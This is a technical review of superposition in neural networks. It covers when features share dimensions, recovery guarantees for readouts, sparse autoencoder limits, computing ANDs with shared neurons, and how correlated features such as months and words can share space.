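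The kurtosis of the features determines which case applies. For a feature f with mean zero, kurtosis is the average of f⁴ divided by the square of the average of f². It is high when a feature is usually near zero and occasionally large. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3.

The toy model of Scherlis and colleagues has to compute a weighted sum of the squares of its features, using fewer squaring neurons than there are features. With two equally important features and one neuron, the calculation is short. Suppose the features are independent, with mean 0, variance 1 and kurtosis κ, and let a₁ and a₂ be the squared lengths of their directions. The expected loss is

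(κ − 1)[(a₁ − 1)² + (a₂ − 1)²] + 4a₁a₂.

The first part of the loss is the error from giving each square the wrong weight. The second is interference from the product of the two features, which appears when their sum is squared but isn't in the target. Storing one feature perfectly and dropping the other (a₁ = 1, a₂ = 0) gives a loss of κ − 1. If the features share the neuron equally, the best squared length is (κ − 1)/(κ + 1) and the loss is 4(κ − 1)/(κ + 1). Sharing gives a lower loss exactly when κ is above 3.

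Another example is a feature that equals +1 or −1 with probability p/2 each, and 0 otherwise. Both f² and f⁴ average p, so the kurtosis is p/p² = 1/p and the threshold is p = 1/3. At p = 0.1, the loss is about 3.3 from sharing and 9 from dropping, while at p = 0.5 it is 1.33 from sharing and 1 from dropping. The ReLU example also had a threshold of one third, but it used a different loss and a different kind of feature, so the match may be a coincidence.

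When features differ in importance, Scherlis and colleagues find that the most important ones each get a whole dimension, the least important get none, and those in between share dimensions. Among the features that share, the most important can be up to (κ − 1)/2 times as important as the least important. For ±1 features, this factor is 49.5 at p = 0.01 and 4.5 at p = 0.1. At p = 1/3 it is 1, so the range of importance over which features share disappears.

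The condition depends on the whole distribution of a feature's values, not only on p. If the active values are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the kurtosis is 1.8/p and the threshold rises to p = 0.6. If they follow a normal distribution, the kurtosis is 3/p, so sharing lowers the average loss at any p below 1. We therefore can't tell whether a feature could share a dimension just from knowing that it is active on 40% of tokens. These thresholds apply to the lowest average loss in one toy model with independent, mean-zero features, and Shi and colleagues caution against transferring them to other models without checking those assumptions.

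### When different inputs produce the same vector

A stored feature can still be unreadable on some inputs. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with three non-negative features whose directions are 120 degrees apart in a plane. The readout takes the dot product of h with each feature's direction and applies a ReLU.

If only the first feature is active, with value 1, the readouts before the ReLU are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the estimates are exactly right. If the first two are active with value 1, the estimates are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which are nonzero for the right features but half their true values. If all three are active with the same value, their directions cancel and h is zero, just as it is when none is active, so no readout of any kind can distinguish these two inputs.

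Adding the same amount to all three features never changes the activation vector h. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with amounts of red, green and blue as the three features. A salmon colour with values (1, 2/3, 2/3) has the same h as a dark red with values (1/3, 0, 0). If at most two of the three features are ever active, h determines the colour uniquely, although recovering it exactly takes a slightly more complex readout than the ReLU.

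A network that stores three features in two dimensions has to give up one direction of variation. Elhage and colleagues point out that, if the features are equally important and equally sparse, it should give up the direction in which they all rise together. When each feature is active with probability p = 0.01, all three are active on one input in a million, so the network loses almost nothing. That rises to one input in eight at p = 0.5.

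When more features are packed into the same number of dimensions, fewer need to be active at once before the readout fails. In an informal write-up of toy-model experiments, Neubauer and Assis report that the best arrangement of six on/off features in two dimensions, for very sparse inputs, is a hexagon with directions of length √2 and biases of −1. Any single active feature is then recovered perfectly, since its own readout is 2 − 1 = 1 and its neighbours' readouts are 1 − 1 = 0. But the directions of two features 120 degrees apart add up to the direction of the feature between them. When both are active, their own readouts are 0 and the readout of the absent feature between them is 1.

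In general, a layer that stores d features in m dimensions leaves at least d − m independent ways to change the feature values without changing h. The values can still be recovered if no two realistic inputs differ by such a change. Two inputs with at most k active features each can differ in at most 2k features, so they produce different h if every change that leaves h the same involves more than 2k features. If the values can be any real numbers, this is possible only when m is at least 2k. A layer with 4,096 dimensions therefore can't preserve every combination of more than 2,048 active features, however good the readout is.

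### How many active features can a readout handle?

Avoiding collisions guarantees that the information is present, but a particular readout may still fail to extract it. The table compares several guarantees, all of which omit constants and assume suitable feature directions. In most cases, random directions are suitable.

| Readout | Requirement | Inputs covered | What it recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
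| One fixed linear readout | m of order k², up to logarithms | Every combination of k features | Every value, to within a fixed tolerance |
| ReLU with thresholds | k up to about √m | Every combination of k features | Which on/off features are active |
| ReLU with thresholds | k up to about m/log d | Random combinations, with high probability | Which on/off features are active |
| Sparse optimisation | m of order k log(d/k) | Every combination of k features | Exact values |

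The difference between k² and k comes from how interference adds up. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/64, or 0.016. If 100 other features are active with value 1 and their overlaps have random signs, most of the interference cancels, leaving a total of typically about 10/64, or 0.16. If all 100 overlaps are positive, the total is 100/64, or 1.6, which is larger than the signal. A guarantee for every combination has to allow for overlaps that all have the same sign. Keeping the sum of k overlaps below ε then requires each to be below ε/k, and random directions achieve this when m is a constant multiple of k² log(d)/ε².

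*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves that cleverer directions can't do much better. The lower bound is of order (k²/log k)·log(d/k), and it holds even if the readout vectors differ from the feature directions. The proof requires k to be small compared with d. For a million features and a tolerance of 0.5, it covers at most 36 active features.

The same paper extends the lower bound to on/off features read by a linear readout followed by a bias and a ReLU. If some input without the feature gives a higher weighted sum than some input with it, no threshold can separate the two correctly, and the ReLU never reverses their order. The nonlinearity that made the two-feature example work therefore makes little difference to the worst case when many features are active.

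Active features are much easier to identify when they occur in random combinations. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that a thresholded ReLU identifies the exact set of active features with high probability as long as k is well below m/log d. The proof assumes that features are either on or off, that they are active independently and equally often, and that their directions are evenly spread and overlap only slightly. The result is consistent with the k² lower bound because the combinations on which the readout fails are rare when features activate at random.

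At realistic sizes, the advantage of the random-case guarantee is smaller than the formulas suggest. With a million features whose directions are spread as evenly as possible in 4,096 dimensions, the explicit constants in the random-case theorem guarantee correct recovery with 99% probability for about 16 active features, while the worst-case theorem guarantees it for 32. The random-case guarantee is higher only above roughly 10,000 dimensions. Both theorems give sufficient conditions, so the readout may well work with more active features, but the proofs don't show that a ReLU could handle hundreds in a layer of this size.

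Sparse optimisation, the method behind the compressed-sensing result, needs the least width in theory. It picks the list of feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that would produce the observed h. This takes an iterative algorithm rather than a single network layer.

The most relevant guarantee depends on the text a model processes. Real combinations of features are neither random nor chosen by an adversary. None of these theorems accounts for correlations between features, which could make interference cancel or accumulate.

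### The width needed to store every feature

The recovery theorems describe what a readout can do with well-chosen directions. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, studied how many features a trained network stores. They trained tied ReLU autoencoders of different widths on 10,000 equally important and equally frequent features, with an average of 50 active per input.

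In narrow networks, the features split into two groups, some with directions of appreciable length and others with directions of nearly zero length, even though nothing in the data distinguished them. As the width increased, more features moved into the first group, until at a critical width the network stored all of them. Even below this width, the networks stored more features than they had dimensions, so superposition doesn't mean that every feature is stored.

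At the critical width, storing a feature adds about as much error as dropping it. Dropping a feature adds an error of roughly its average squared value, whatever the width. If the feature is stored, its readout picks up interference from about k other features, with a variance proportional to k/m. Inactive features outnumber active ones by about d/k to one, so the bias must be negative enough to set nearly all the inactive readouts to zero, and this distorts the values of the active ones. The resulting error per active feature is proportional to k log(d/k)/m, so the two errors are comparable when m is of order k log(d/k). The same expression applies to sparse optimisation, but here it describes average squared error in networks with a simple ReLU readout and doesn't guarantee that any particular input is readable.

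The table applies the formula to a million features, with natural logarithms and the unknown constant set to 1. The real constant depends on how the feature values are distributed, so the widths are not predictions for any actual model.

| Average active features, k | p | Illustrative critical width | Features per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001 | 921 | 1,086 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 6,908 | 145 |
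| 10,000 | 0.01 | 46,052 | 22 |

A hundredfold increase in k raises the critical width fiftyfold. On the same assumptions, a layer with 4,096 dimensions could store all million features only if about 545 or fewer were active on average. If the constant were 2, the limit would be about 250. Features can therefore be too dense for the layer to store them all even when each is active on fewer than one token in a thousand.

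Well below the critical width, most of the error comes from dropped features, and the error grows in proportion to k. Well above it, the error comes from interference and grows roughly as k². This is steeper than the roughly proportional increase that Liu and colleagues reported for networks that stored every feature. Part of the growth occurs because there are more active values to reconstruct. For the value distribution Guo and colleagues used, their formula implies that the unexplained share of the variance is about k log(d/k)/(2m). With a million features (d) and 4,096 dimensions (m), that is 6% for k = 50 and 11% for k = 100.

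Guo and colleagues also made some features more frequent than others while keeping the average k fixed. The frequent features took up more of the space and had less interference, which lowered the total error. But the critical width rose, because the network stored the rarest features last. If language models behave similarly, rare features would be the first to disappear when a layer is too narrow, even though they fit the sparse view best.

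### Toy models away from high sparsity

Most toy experiments focus on very sparse inputs. Neubauer and Assis tested denser ones, using networks that represented six equally important on/off features in two dimensions. They trained 200 networks for each combination of nine sparsity levels and two kinds of starting point. Every input had at least one active feature. When inputs averaged up to about 1.2 active features, the best networks formed hexagons. They formed pentagons at about 1.3 and quadrilaterals at about 1.9.

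For the densest inputs, which had nearly four active features on average, the best networks still gave most features a direction instead of going back to storing two features on two axes. But the biases became positive, so the ReLU rarely set an output to zero. The average squared error was slightly above 0.15 per feature, about what the best purely linear compression of such data would give. This fits the calculation for two always-active features, in which storing mixtures is as good as storing individual features. The perpendicular axes in the 2022 experiment seem to depend on some features being more important than others.

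Training does not always find the best arrangement. Networks that started from random quadrilaterals often ended with one or more features that never recovered from poor initialization, and their losses were higher on average. Elhage and colleagues had similar trouble with two-dimensional networks and had to train each one several times.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) repeated the phase-diagram experiment with 20 dimensions. With only 20 features, each can have its own dimension, so none need to overlap. Yet after 1,500 training steps, about 8% of features appeared to be in superposition at p = 0.05, and 82% at p = 0.01. After 8,000 steps, none did. Rare features appear in few training examples, so the network needs longer to separate them from the others. Undertraining can therefore be mistaken for superposition, especially at high sparsity, where the theory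 also predicts superposition.

Bal then increased the number of features and counted a feature as dedicated, meaning it had a dimension to itself, if its dimensionality was above 0.9. The table shows the share of features that were dedicated, averaged over three training runs.

| p | 40 features | 80 features | 160 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.26 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
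| 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| 0.2 or less | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The top row can't mean what its label suggests, since 160 features can't each have their own dimension when there are only 20. Bal's formula for dimensionality has ‖wᵢ‖² in the numerator, where the 2022 formula, written in the same form, has ‖wᵢ‖⁴. As a result, Bal's version gives 1 for every feature whenever the network projects the feature values onto a 20-dimensional subspace, even if that mixes all of them together. The 2022 version would give an average of 20/160, or 0.125. It seems better to read the table as showing where networks stop behaving like a linear compression. With 40 features this has largely happened by p = 0.7, and with 80 or 160 it happens around p = 0.4.

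The same difference affects what Bal calls diffuse sharing. With 160 features at p = 0.01, every feature had a dimensionality of about 0.08 by Bal's formula, although the directions were longer than usual. Converting to the 2022 formula gives about 0.11, close to the 0.125 that each feature would get if all 160 shared the space equally. This looks like ordinary superposition among many features rather than a new regime.

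All these networks use every dimension on every input. Many current language models instead use a mixture of experts, in which a small router network sends each input to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, built a toy version in which each expert is a small tied autoencoder. With 100 features and 20 dimensions in total, an ordinary network stored more features per dimension than any of the mixtures, which stored about one per dimension. Features overlapped less when the dimensions were divided among more experts.

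With two or three experts, the abrupt switches in the phase diagram also gave way to more gradual changes in how a feature was treated as its sparsity and importance varied. Between roughly p = 0.3 and p = 0.5, some of the mixtures showed no consistent strategy. Although the mixtures had less overlap, the ordinary network had lower reconstruction error at every sparsity level, and the gap narrowed only as the number of experts grew. Results from ordinary toy networks may therefore overstate the overlap in mixture-of-experts models, although these experiments are too small to show by how much.

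### What a sparse autoencoder recovers

The recovery theorems assume that the feature directions are known, but an SAE has to learn them from activation vectors. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether an SAE that reaches the lowest possible training loss would recover the true features. They derived a formula for the optimal weights and concluded that such an SAE generally would not, unless the true features are extremely sparse.

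In their solution, the SAE's weights match the true feature directions, apart from their order and some unused latents, so the errors are in the recovered feature values. Cui and colleagues report that features can shrink, sometimes so much that a different latent becomes the most active one, and in severe cases vanish. This can happen with the three directions at 120 degrees when each feature is read out along its own direction. If the first two features both have value 1, the estimates are 0.5 and 0.5. If the second has value 0.4 instead, the estimates are 0.8 and 0, so the second feature has vanished even though its direction is correct. Neither problem occurs when only one feature is active.

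An SAE can therefore have a latent for every true feature and still misidentify which ones are active on a dense input. Evaluations that compare only directions would miss this. Reconstruction error could miss it too, since Cui and colleagues show that an SAE can rebuild the activation vector well without recovering the feature values. Their result concerns the average over inputs, and an SAE that does well on average can still fail on unusual combinations of features.

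Cui and colleagues propose narrowing the gap by weighting the coordinates of the activation vector during training. Coordinates that mostly reflect one feature get weights near 1, and those that mix several get smaller weights. This improved recovery on synthetic data and made the latents of SAEs for pretrained language and vision models easier to interpret. In a pretrained model, however, nobody knows which coordinates mix several features, so the weights have to be based on proxies, such as how much a coordinate varies or how similar its activating inputs are in meaning.

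## Computing with features that share neurons

If a layer stores the features "the text is in French" and "the text is a recipe", the network still has to compute "the text is a French recipe". This feature is the logical AND of the other two, so it equals 1 only when both are 1. A linear readout can't produce it, because if the readout is 0 when neither feature is active and 0 when either one is active alone, it must also be 0 when both are active.

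A single ReLU neuron can compute the AND of two binary features, because ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 1) is 1 when both are on and 0 otherwise. But a thousand features have 499,500 pairs, so giving each pair its own neuron quickly becomes impractical. There can also be more active outputs than active inputs. If k features are active, k(k − 1)/2 of the ANDs are true, which is 45 for k = 10 and 4,950 for k = 100.

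Features also need to be stored more cleanly for computation than for detection. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), Hänni, Mendel and colleagues give the example of points in a square, with one feature for the right half and another for the upper half. A straight line detects each feature perfectly, but no single ReLU layer makes their AND detectable by a straight line, because points with and without a feature can lie arbitrarily close together. They therefore require every feature's readout to be within a fixed error ε of its true value, and interference counts toward that error.

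### Random groups of neurons

If only a few features are active at once, many ANDs of features can share neurons. In the construction by Hänni and colleagues, each neuron reads a random subset of the input features with weight 1 and has a bias of −1. Its output is therefore the number of active features in its subset minus one, or 0 if none is active. To read "French and recipe", one averages the outputs of the neurons connected to both features.

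Suppose the text is French and humorous but not a recipe. Most neurons in the group receive only one active feature and correctly output 0. But any that are also connected to "humorous" receive two active features and wrongly output 1. Averaging over the group keeps the resulting error small as long as few neurons are affected.

The number affected depends on k and on the probability q that a neuron reads a given feature. If one member of the pair is active, each of the other k − 1 active features adds q to the average readout, so the expected value is (k − 1)q instead of 0. If both are active, the expected value is 1 + (k − 2)q. If neither is active, a neuron fires falsely only when it reads at least two other active features, and the expected value is kq − 1 + (1 − q)^k. The table shows these values for q = 0.05.

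| Active features, k | Neither of the pair active | One active | Both active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 1.40 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.95 | 1.90 |
| 100 | 4.01 | 4.95 | 5.90 |

With three active features, the readout is close to a true AND. With 20, a pair with only one active member reads 0.95, nearly what a pair with both active should read. With 100, almost every neuron is above its threshold, so the ReLU has hardly any effect. The readout then rises by about 0.95 for each active member of the pair, so it counts them instead of computing their AND. A higher threshold could still pick out the pairs with both members active if every input had the same number of active features, but not if that number varied widely.

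Hänni and colleagues make q smaller as the layer gets wider, in proportion to log²d/√m. When at least one member of the pair is active, their bound on the error is of order k² log²d/√m. For any fixed k, the error approaches zero as the width grows, and a width of order log⁸d/ε² is enough to read all pairs to within ε. But if k doubles, the width must grow about 16 times to keep the bound constant. The bound is pessimistic for typical inputs, since the average errors in the table grow roughly in proportion to k.

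The guarantee is also a poor guide to realistic sizes. For a million features, Shi and colleagues calculate that log⁸d is about 25 billion, using base-2 logarithms. That is a twentieth of the number of pairs, but far larger than the width of any real layer.

If the inputs are also in superposition, the required width rises to order √d/ε², ignoring logarithms. Errors can also build up across chained layers, so Hänni and colleagues insert correction layers that round the feature values back towards whole numbers. Their proofs for these correction layers assume that k is at most about m^(1/3), or 16 for a width of 4,096, again ignoring logarithms. Hänni and colleagues list dense features among the limitations of their theory and leave open whether a significant fraction of real features are sparse.

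### The gap between storing and computing

A layer of width m can store exponentially many features if only a fixed number are active at once. Adler and Shavit (2024) proved in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that the limit for computation is much lower. They consider a single architecture that can perform every task in a family with suitable parameters. In one family, each task is to compute an ordered list of N pairwise ANDs.

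The proof is essentially a counting argument. A set of N outputs can be ordered in N! ways, and each ordering needs its own parameter setting, so the parameters must contain about N log N bits. A fixed number of m-by-m weight matrices, with a constant number of bits per weight, holds only about m² bits, so N can be at most of order m²/log m. For a width of 4,096, this limit is about 2 million outputs if we set the unknown constant to 1 and use natural logarithms.

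This limits what an architecture can do across the whole family, but a particular trained network can exceed it. The construction for all pairs does so because it performs one fixed task. The limit assumes fixed depth and precision, but it holds even if the network makes errors on nearly half of a specified set of test inputs. Adler and Shavit's bound for networks with errors is weaker, at about N bits, if the order of the outputs doesn't matter. All these bounds already hold with two active inputs, so density doesn't cause the gap.

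Density does matter for the network that Adler and Shavit built to show that the limit is nearly achievable. It computes any list of N ANDs exactly with about √N log N neurons per layer and a constant number of layers, provided at most two inputs are active. The network assigns most ANDs their own random group of neurons and sends both inputs there. Inputs that appear in very many ANDs need separate treatment, and one block of the network switches off when two of these are active. This is harmless if no other input is active, but with a third active input the block would wrongly output zeros.

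Their remedy is to make copies of the network in pairs and assign each input at random to one copy in each pair. With three active inputs, the chance that a particular two are assigned to the same copy without the third is 1/4, so with enough pairs, some copy will receive only those two. With k active inputs, the chance falls to 1/2^(k−1). This is consistent with Adler and Shavit's overall result that the method multiplies the number of neurons by a factor of order k·2^k·log d. Leaving out the logarithm, the factor is 8 for two active inputs, 10,240 for ten and 21 million for twenty.

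The exponential growth may come from this construction, since the error bounds for the all-pairs network grow only polynomially with k. But there is some reason to expect a real barrier when any number of inputs can be active. Adler and Shavit, crediting Ryan Williams, note that in that case a single layer computing N ANDs with far fewer than N/log N neurons would refute the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture, a standard conjecture about how quickly a computer can find two perpendicular vectors in a large collection. If the conjecture is true, sharing neurons in one layer without some limit on density could reduce the number of neurons by at most about a logarithmic factor.

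### The compressed-computation dispute

None of this shows that training finds such solutions. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a network that seemed to find one. The network had 50 ReLU neurons and 100 input features. Each feature was usually zero and otherwise between −1 and 1. The target output for a feature with value *x* was *x* + ReLU(*x*), so the network had to compute 100 nonlinear functions with 50 neurons.

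A simple baseline computes 50 of the ReLUs perfectly and ignores the rest. An active feature is positive half the time, with an average squared value of 1/3, so ignoring it adds an average of 1/6 to the squared error per activation. Averaged over all 100 features, the loss is 0.083. The trained network beat this baseline on sparse inputs, which looked like evidence that features were sharing neurons. But Braun and colleagues suspected that the network's solution depended less on sparsity than computation in superposition should.

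In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) traced the advantage to a side effect of the architecture. The network first placed the 100 features along fixed random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space, and a residual connection carried them directly to the output. Because random directions overlap slightly, each feature leaked into the outputs of the others. The neurons' target was therefore ReLU(f) + Mf instead of ReLU(f), where the matrix M corrects for this leakage. Mf is linear, so reducing the error on it doesn't show how many ReLUs the network computes.

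Several tests supported this explanation. When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the network no longer beat the baseline on sparse inputs. A network trained with M returned to the baseline loss as soon as they continued its training without M. The advantage grew as they increased the size of M's entries to about 0.03, which is roughly how much two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically overlap, and shrank beyond that. Bhagat and colleagues did not fully explain the trained network, and Shi and colleagues caution that the curves come from single runs without error bars.

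The solution also depended on how sparse the training inputs were. Below about p = 0.05, the network with mixing handled all 100 features about equally well. Above about p = 0.2, it gave 50 features a neuron each and approximated the others by a constant. Outputting a dropped feature's average instead of 0 cuts its squared error by a fraction 0.375p, which is under 2% at p = 0.05 but 37.5% if every feature is always active. The network had no biases, so it built the constant from the activity of the other features. The dense solution is a clear example of a network computing half its functions and dropping the rest, though Bhagat and colleagues found it "not particularly interesting".

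Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, obtained a shared code by changing the loss. They removed the residual connection, so that the target was exactly ReLU(f), and minimised the fourth power of the error instead of its square. The fourth power favours spreading errors across features. For example, errors of 1 and 0 on two features give a lower total squared error than errors of 0.75 on both (1 against 1.125), but a higher total fourth power (1 against 0.63).

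With squared error, the network again learned half the features and ignored the others. The standard deviation of the error across features, divided by the mean error, was 0.999. For all five larger exponents tested, from 2.5 to 8, this ratio was between 0.028 and 0.046, so all features had nearly the same error.

Under the fourth-power loss, each feature used 5–7 of the 50 neurons and each neuron served 10–12 features. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one feature's activation values onto another feature's neurons, the second feature's output became the strongest in every pair they tested. Baselines without sharing had 26–28 times the trained network's loss. This is good evidence for a shared code in this network, although the network's outputs were only about 81% of their correct values. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim attribute the shortfall to interference, since weaker outputs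 also leak less into the outputs of inactive features.

They trained only at p = 0.02, with two active features on average. The baselines also look especially bad under a loss that punishes large errors so heavily. Training with squared error leads to the solution in which features don't share neurons, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that sharing gives a higher squared error.

### Functions that random neurons already contain

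The AND of two features may be readable from a layer's neurons even if the network never learned to compute it. Hänni and colleagues proved that a wide enough untrained layer with random weights makes all pairwise ANDs readable on sparse inputs. For a given pair, the readout adds the outputs of neurons whose weights on the two features have the same sign and subtracts those whose weights have opposite signs.

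When both features are active, two weights of the same sign push a neuron's input strongly up or down, while weights of opposite sign partly cancel. The ReLU keeps positive inputs and sets negative ones to zero, so same-sign neurons have a higher average output than opposite-sign neurons. When only one feature is active, the weight on the other has no effect, and the two groups have the same average output.

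A probe that finds "French recipe" in a language model therefore doesn't show that the model uses this feature, or even learned to compute it. Hänni and colleagues suggest this could explain why Sam Marks was able to train probes for arbitrary XORs ("one or the other but not both") in language models. They give the same warning about features that sparse autoencoders find.

Dense activity also makes the random readouts less accurate. For normally distributed weights, the sign-based readout has a typical error of roughly 2.8k/√m, where k is the number of active features and m is the number of neurons. In a layer with 4,096 neurons, the error is about 0.4 with ten active features and over 4 with a hundred. The readout for a true AND differs from that for a false one by only 1. A fitted probe could do somewhat better. Still, if probes for arbitrary combinations succeeded on dense inputs, random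 weights would be a less likely explanation than they are on sparse inputs.

Trained networks can learn something similar. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks to compute all pairwise ANDs of 100 inputs, usually with three inputs active at a time and 1,000 neurons. Every neuron received every input, rather than a small subset, through one of two weights, typically about 0.1 or −0.25, and contributed to every output. The networks learned this dense circuit even when they had enough neurons to give each pair its own. Readouts fitted to a frozen random first layer looked similar, and the learned weights improved the loss by only a constant factor.

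Newgas's approximate analysis gives an error variance of order k²/m for this circuit and k/(√m·log²d) for the sparse random construction. The dense circuit has lower error when few inputs are active, but its error grows faster with k. With about ten or more active inputs, the networks tended to learn degenerate solutions, particularly when they had no more neurons than inputs. One was roughly 0.4(f₁ + f₂), which gives 0.4 for one active input and 0.8 for two. Like the bottom row of the table for the random construction, this adds the inputs without computing their AND.

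### The missing experiment on dense inputs

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) come closest to a systematic test of density in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*. They trained 400 small networks with squared or fourth-power loss and calculated how many on/off features could be active at once before a linear rule with a threshold could no longer detect every feature. The table shows results for networks with twice as many features as neurons. Every feature remains detectable, whichever features are active, as long as fewer are active than the value shown.

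| Neurons | Fourth-power loss | Untrained random weights | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 6.0 | 4.4 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 8.0 | 6.2 | 1.01 |
| 400 | 10.5 | 8.9 | 1.07 |

With squared loss, at least one feature becomes undetectable as soon as two are active, which fits the tendency to drop features. The fourth-power loss does much better than squared loss, but it tolerates only one or two more active features than random weights do. These limits are for the worst case, so a typical combination may remain readable with many more features active. They also concern whether the inputs can still be read from the neurons' weighted sums, before the ReLU, not whether the network computes its outputs correctly.

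Borobia and colleagues trained at only two activation rates, p = 0.01 and p = 0.02, and Newgas did not run a full sweep over sparsity. Bhagat and colleagues varied p widely, but they used squared loss, under which the network shared neurons only when the target included mixing. So nobody seems to have measured what happens to a network known to compute in superposition as its inputs become dense.

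It would take little compute to train the network of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim at values of p from 0.02 to 1, with and without correlations between features, and compare it at each value with the baseline that computes half the functions and replaces the others with constants. Repeating the test of moving activations between features would show whether the shared code still works. If it doesn't, the errors on individual features would show whether the network drops some functions or computes all of them less accurately as p rises. Anyone interpreting the network would need to know which, because a dropped function is absent on every input, whereas a badly computed one might still work when few features are active.

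## The view that correlated features support one another

Most of the toy models so far draw each feature independently, so anything one feature adds to another's readout is noise. But in real text, words such as "Christmas" and "December" tend to occur together, so if the readout of "Christmas" picks up some of "December", this usually pushes the readout in the right direction. Prieto and colleagues argue that networks exploit this, and that interference between correlated features can help store them.

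### Interference that adds to the signal

In the tied autoencoder, the readout of feature i before the ReLU is the signal ‖wᵢ‖²fᵢ plus interference from the other features and a constant. Suppose a layer has one dimension for two features that always have the same value. If their directions were opposite, the features would always cancel and the layer would store nothing. If both directions are 1/√2, the readout of the first feature is 0.5f₁ + 0.5f₂, which equals f₁ because f₁ = f₂. The error is then zero however often the features are active, even though half of the estimate is interference.

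The correlation need not be perfect. If the two features have equal variance and correlation r, this arrangement recovers each of them with R² = (1 + r)/2 for any p. For on/off features with opposite directions and a ReLU readout, R² is 1 − p/(1 − p) − r, which falls as r rises.

| p | Correlation r | R², same direction, linear readout | R², opposite directions, ReLU readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
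| 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.95 | −0.90 |

Even for very rare features, the shared direction does better once r exceeds about one third.

The general version of this arrangement is principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the m directions along which the data vary most and discards the rest. A tied autoencoder without a ReLU does best by doing exactly this, with WᵀW projecting the list of feature values onto the top m components. If we measure every value from its average, the constant drops out. Writing εᵢ for the error fᵢ − f̂ᵢ and rearranging the readout gives

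interference on feature i = (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)fᵢ − εᵢ.

When the covariance matrix of the features has rank m or less, meaning that their values vary in at most m independent ways, the error is zero and the interference is proportional to the signal. Real data at best come close to this, and the error is then the variation outside the top m components.

The correlated pair is an example of linear superposition because a linear readout can recover both features. The opposite pair of rare, independent features is an example of nonlinear superposition.

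Shi and colleagues show that when d uncorrelated features of equal variance share m dimensions, every linear readout loses at least d − m features' worth of variance, which is 90% of the total for 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions. When features are correlated, the best linear readout loses only the variance in the discarded components, which can be small even when features far outnumber dimensions. The argument does not assume sparsity, so features that are often active together can share space with little loss, as long as new inputs keep the same correlations.

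### Twelve features on a circle

An autoencoder with a ReLU could use either kind of superposition. To see which it would learn, Prieto and colleagues generated 12 on/off features arranged in a circle like the months of the year. For each sample, they picked a month, added a little noise to its position on the circle, and turned on each feature with a probability that was higher for features closer to that position. Neighbouring features are therefore often on together, and opposite ones rarely are.

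With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU network found much the same solution as PCA, arranging the 12 feature directions in a circle. From six to ten dimensions, it arranged them in opposite pairs. Six dimensions are exactly enough for six pairs, and the ReLU makes few errors if the two features in a pair rarely occur together. With 12 dimensions, each feature had its own dimension and the directions no longer formed a circle. The data were the same throughout, so the geometry reflected the correlations only when the network was short of dimensions.

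Weight decay, a common training penalty on the sum of the squared weights, also favours the PCA-like solution. If the network relies on a ReLU to filter out interference, each stored feature needs a direction of length about 1, so the squared weights add up to about d, the number of features. For a projection onto m components, they add up to m. With 10,000 features and 1,000 dimensions, the second total is a tenth of the first. Weight decay alone does not explain why a network would learn the PCA-like solution, because storing 1,000 features and dropping the other 9,000 would give the same low total. Correlations between features allow a low-norm network to reconstruct the other 9,000 as well.

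### Ten thousand words

Prieto and colleagues then used WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They took the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding function words such as prepositions, and treated each word as a feature with value 1 if it appears in a block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. This "bag of words" ignores order and repetition. It produced about 1.6 million training samples in which the features are known and their correlations come from real text.

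At width 200, the tied ReLU autoencoder gave related words similar directions, which produced clusters of verbs, names and sports terms. A cluster of science words contained smaller groups for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. The clusters were weaker at width 800 but returned when training included weight decay, as the norm argument predicts. At width 1,000, the 12 months formed a circle. Applying PCA directly to the month entries of the data also gives a circle, so the circle seems to come from the text.

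A linear readout recovered the months with R² = 0.98, so they count as being in linear superposition. But the definition accepts any overlap between directions, however slight, so a word with nearly a whole dimension to itself also qualifies. At width 800, with the threshold for recovery set at R² = 0.5, the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition and 4,073 others were in nonlinear superposition. The ReLU was therefore still essential for most of the words that the network could recover. A linear readout worked only for the densest features, and for some of them it may have worked just because they overlapped little with others.

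Changing the length of the passages gave the result most relevant to density. Longer passages contain more different words, so k rises. Yet as passages got longer, fewer principal components were needed to explain 95% of the variance, and a linear readout could reproduce more of the ReLU network's output. With independent features, by contrast, a higher k makes storage harder. A long passage on one subject activates many words, but the subject largely determines which ones.

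### Words in unusual company

The benefit disappears on inputs that break the usual correlations. If only the first of the two correlated features is on, both readouts are 0.5, when they should be 1 and 0. In a PCA-like autoencoder, a feature that occurs alone has a readout of about ‖wᵢ‖², ignoring the constant. This averages m/d over all features, or 0.1 for 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions.

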